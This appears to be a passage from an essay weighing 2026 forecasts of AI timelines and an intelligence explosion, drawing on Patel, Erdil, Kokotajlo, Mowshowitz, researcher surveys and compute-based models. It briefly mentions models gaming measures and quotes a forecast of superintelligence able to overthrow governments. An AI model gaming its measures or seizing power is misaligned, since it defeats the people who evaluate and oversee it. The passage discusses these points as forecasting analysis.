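Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the essay of 13 November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason for the change. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and produces results that a computer can check.

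A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and gives the example of GPT-6, which can solve Millennium problems but can't do a video editor's job. But Patel argues in answer to Wu that better learning methods tend to apply widely. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs. These are two very successful methods picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often an improvement on a measurable task carries over to work that is hard to measure. Patel's forecast depends most on such improvements carrying over often. It assumes that few ideas are missing only in the sense that AI can find the remaining ones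 by trying things and checking the results.

Erdil's forecast depends on r and on compute. In the 27 November debate, Patel says Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably could, and expects weaknesses such as inefficient use of data to disappear quickly once AI runs the research. In his view, some ideas may well be missing, but automated researchers will find them.

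If we treat the explosion and full automation as the same event, Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is about 10% a year, while reaching 50% by 2040 requires only about 4% a year after that. So Erdil seems to expect either a fast change soon or a much slower one. Erdil's dates have also moved earlier since an April 2025 interview with Patel, in which Erdil expected AGI to take another three decades.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Garicano and Imas, the economists Naam cites, estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But ideas for better chips also got harder to find for decades, while r stayed well above 1.

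### Surveys and older forecasts

The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023 and published in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 if that meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 if it meant machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that could do the first should be able to do the second, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether they were asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given chance.

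By December 2025, combined forecasts from the prediction websites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Their users follow AI news closely and revise their forecasts often, but many read the same reports as the professional forecasters.

A much older method compares computers with the brain and assumes that AGI will arrive roughly when companies have enough compute. This is nearly a pure version of the spending claim. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used it to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which now looks impressive. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 to predict 2040. Cotra's 2020 version added algorithmic progress and had a median of 2050. Davidson's later model added AI's help with research and gave 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson's model assumed, and with updated figures it gives dates in the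 late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of the error therefore came from underestimating how fast the inputs would grow. That counts in favour of the method, although it still can't show whether AGI needs another breakthrough.

### How much of this is new evidence

Several of these forecasts rely on the same evidence. Davidson and Houlden drew heavily on the estimates of r by Erdil and colleagues, so their 60% chance that r exceeds 1 adds judgement but no independent measurement. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their revision, and Patel cites it near the start of the November essay, so treating their forecasts as separate evidence would count the report twice.

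Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also points out how small this circle is. Cotra, who wrote one of the best-known analyses of METR's report, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who made one of the most alarming forecasts. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of that forecast: a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. People who know each other can still reason well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

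Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) argues that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their work was going. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Failed forecasts are also evidence, because they show which assumptions were wrong. Besides the miss in the AI Futures Project's August model, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate holds up, both forecasts underestimated either how much AI helps researchers or how much that help matters when chips are scarce. Other forecasts were too high. For example, Naam found that the time horizons in AI 2027 were far longer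 than those for real work inside OpenAI.

Whether an explosion happens before 2029 will only partly settle the argument. Someone who starts out undecided between Erdil's 20% and a figure of 50% for Kokotajlo should end up about 62% confident that Erdil had the better forecast if no explosion comes, and about 71% confident that Kokotajlo did if one does. Smaller predictions can be checked sooner. Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those abilities lie outside AI research, so whether AI gains them is evidence about the step that METR's report couldn't test.
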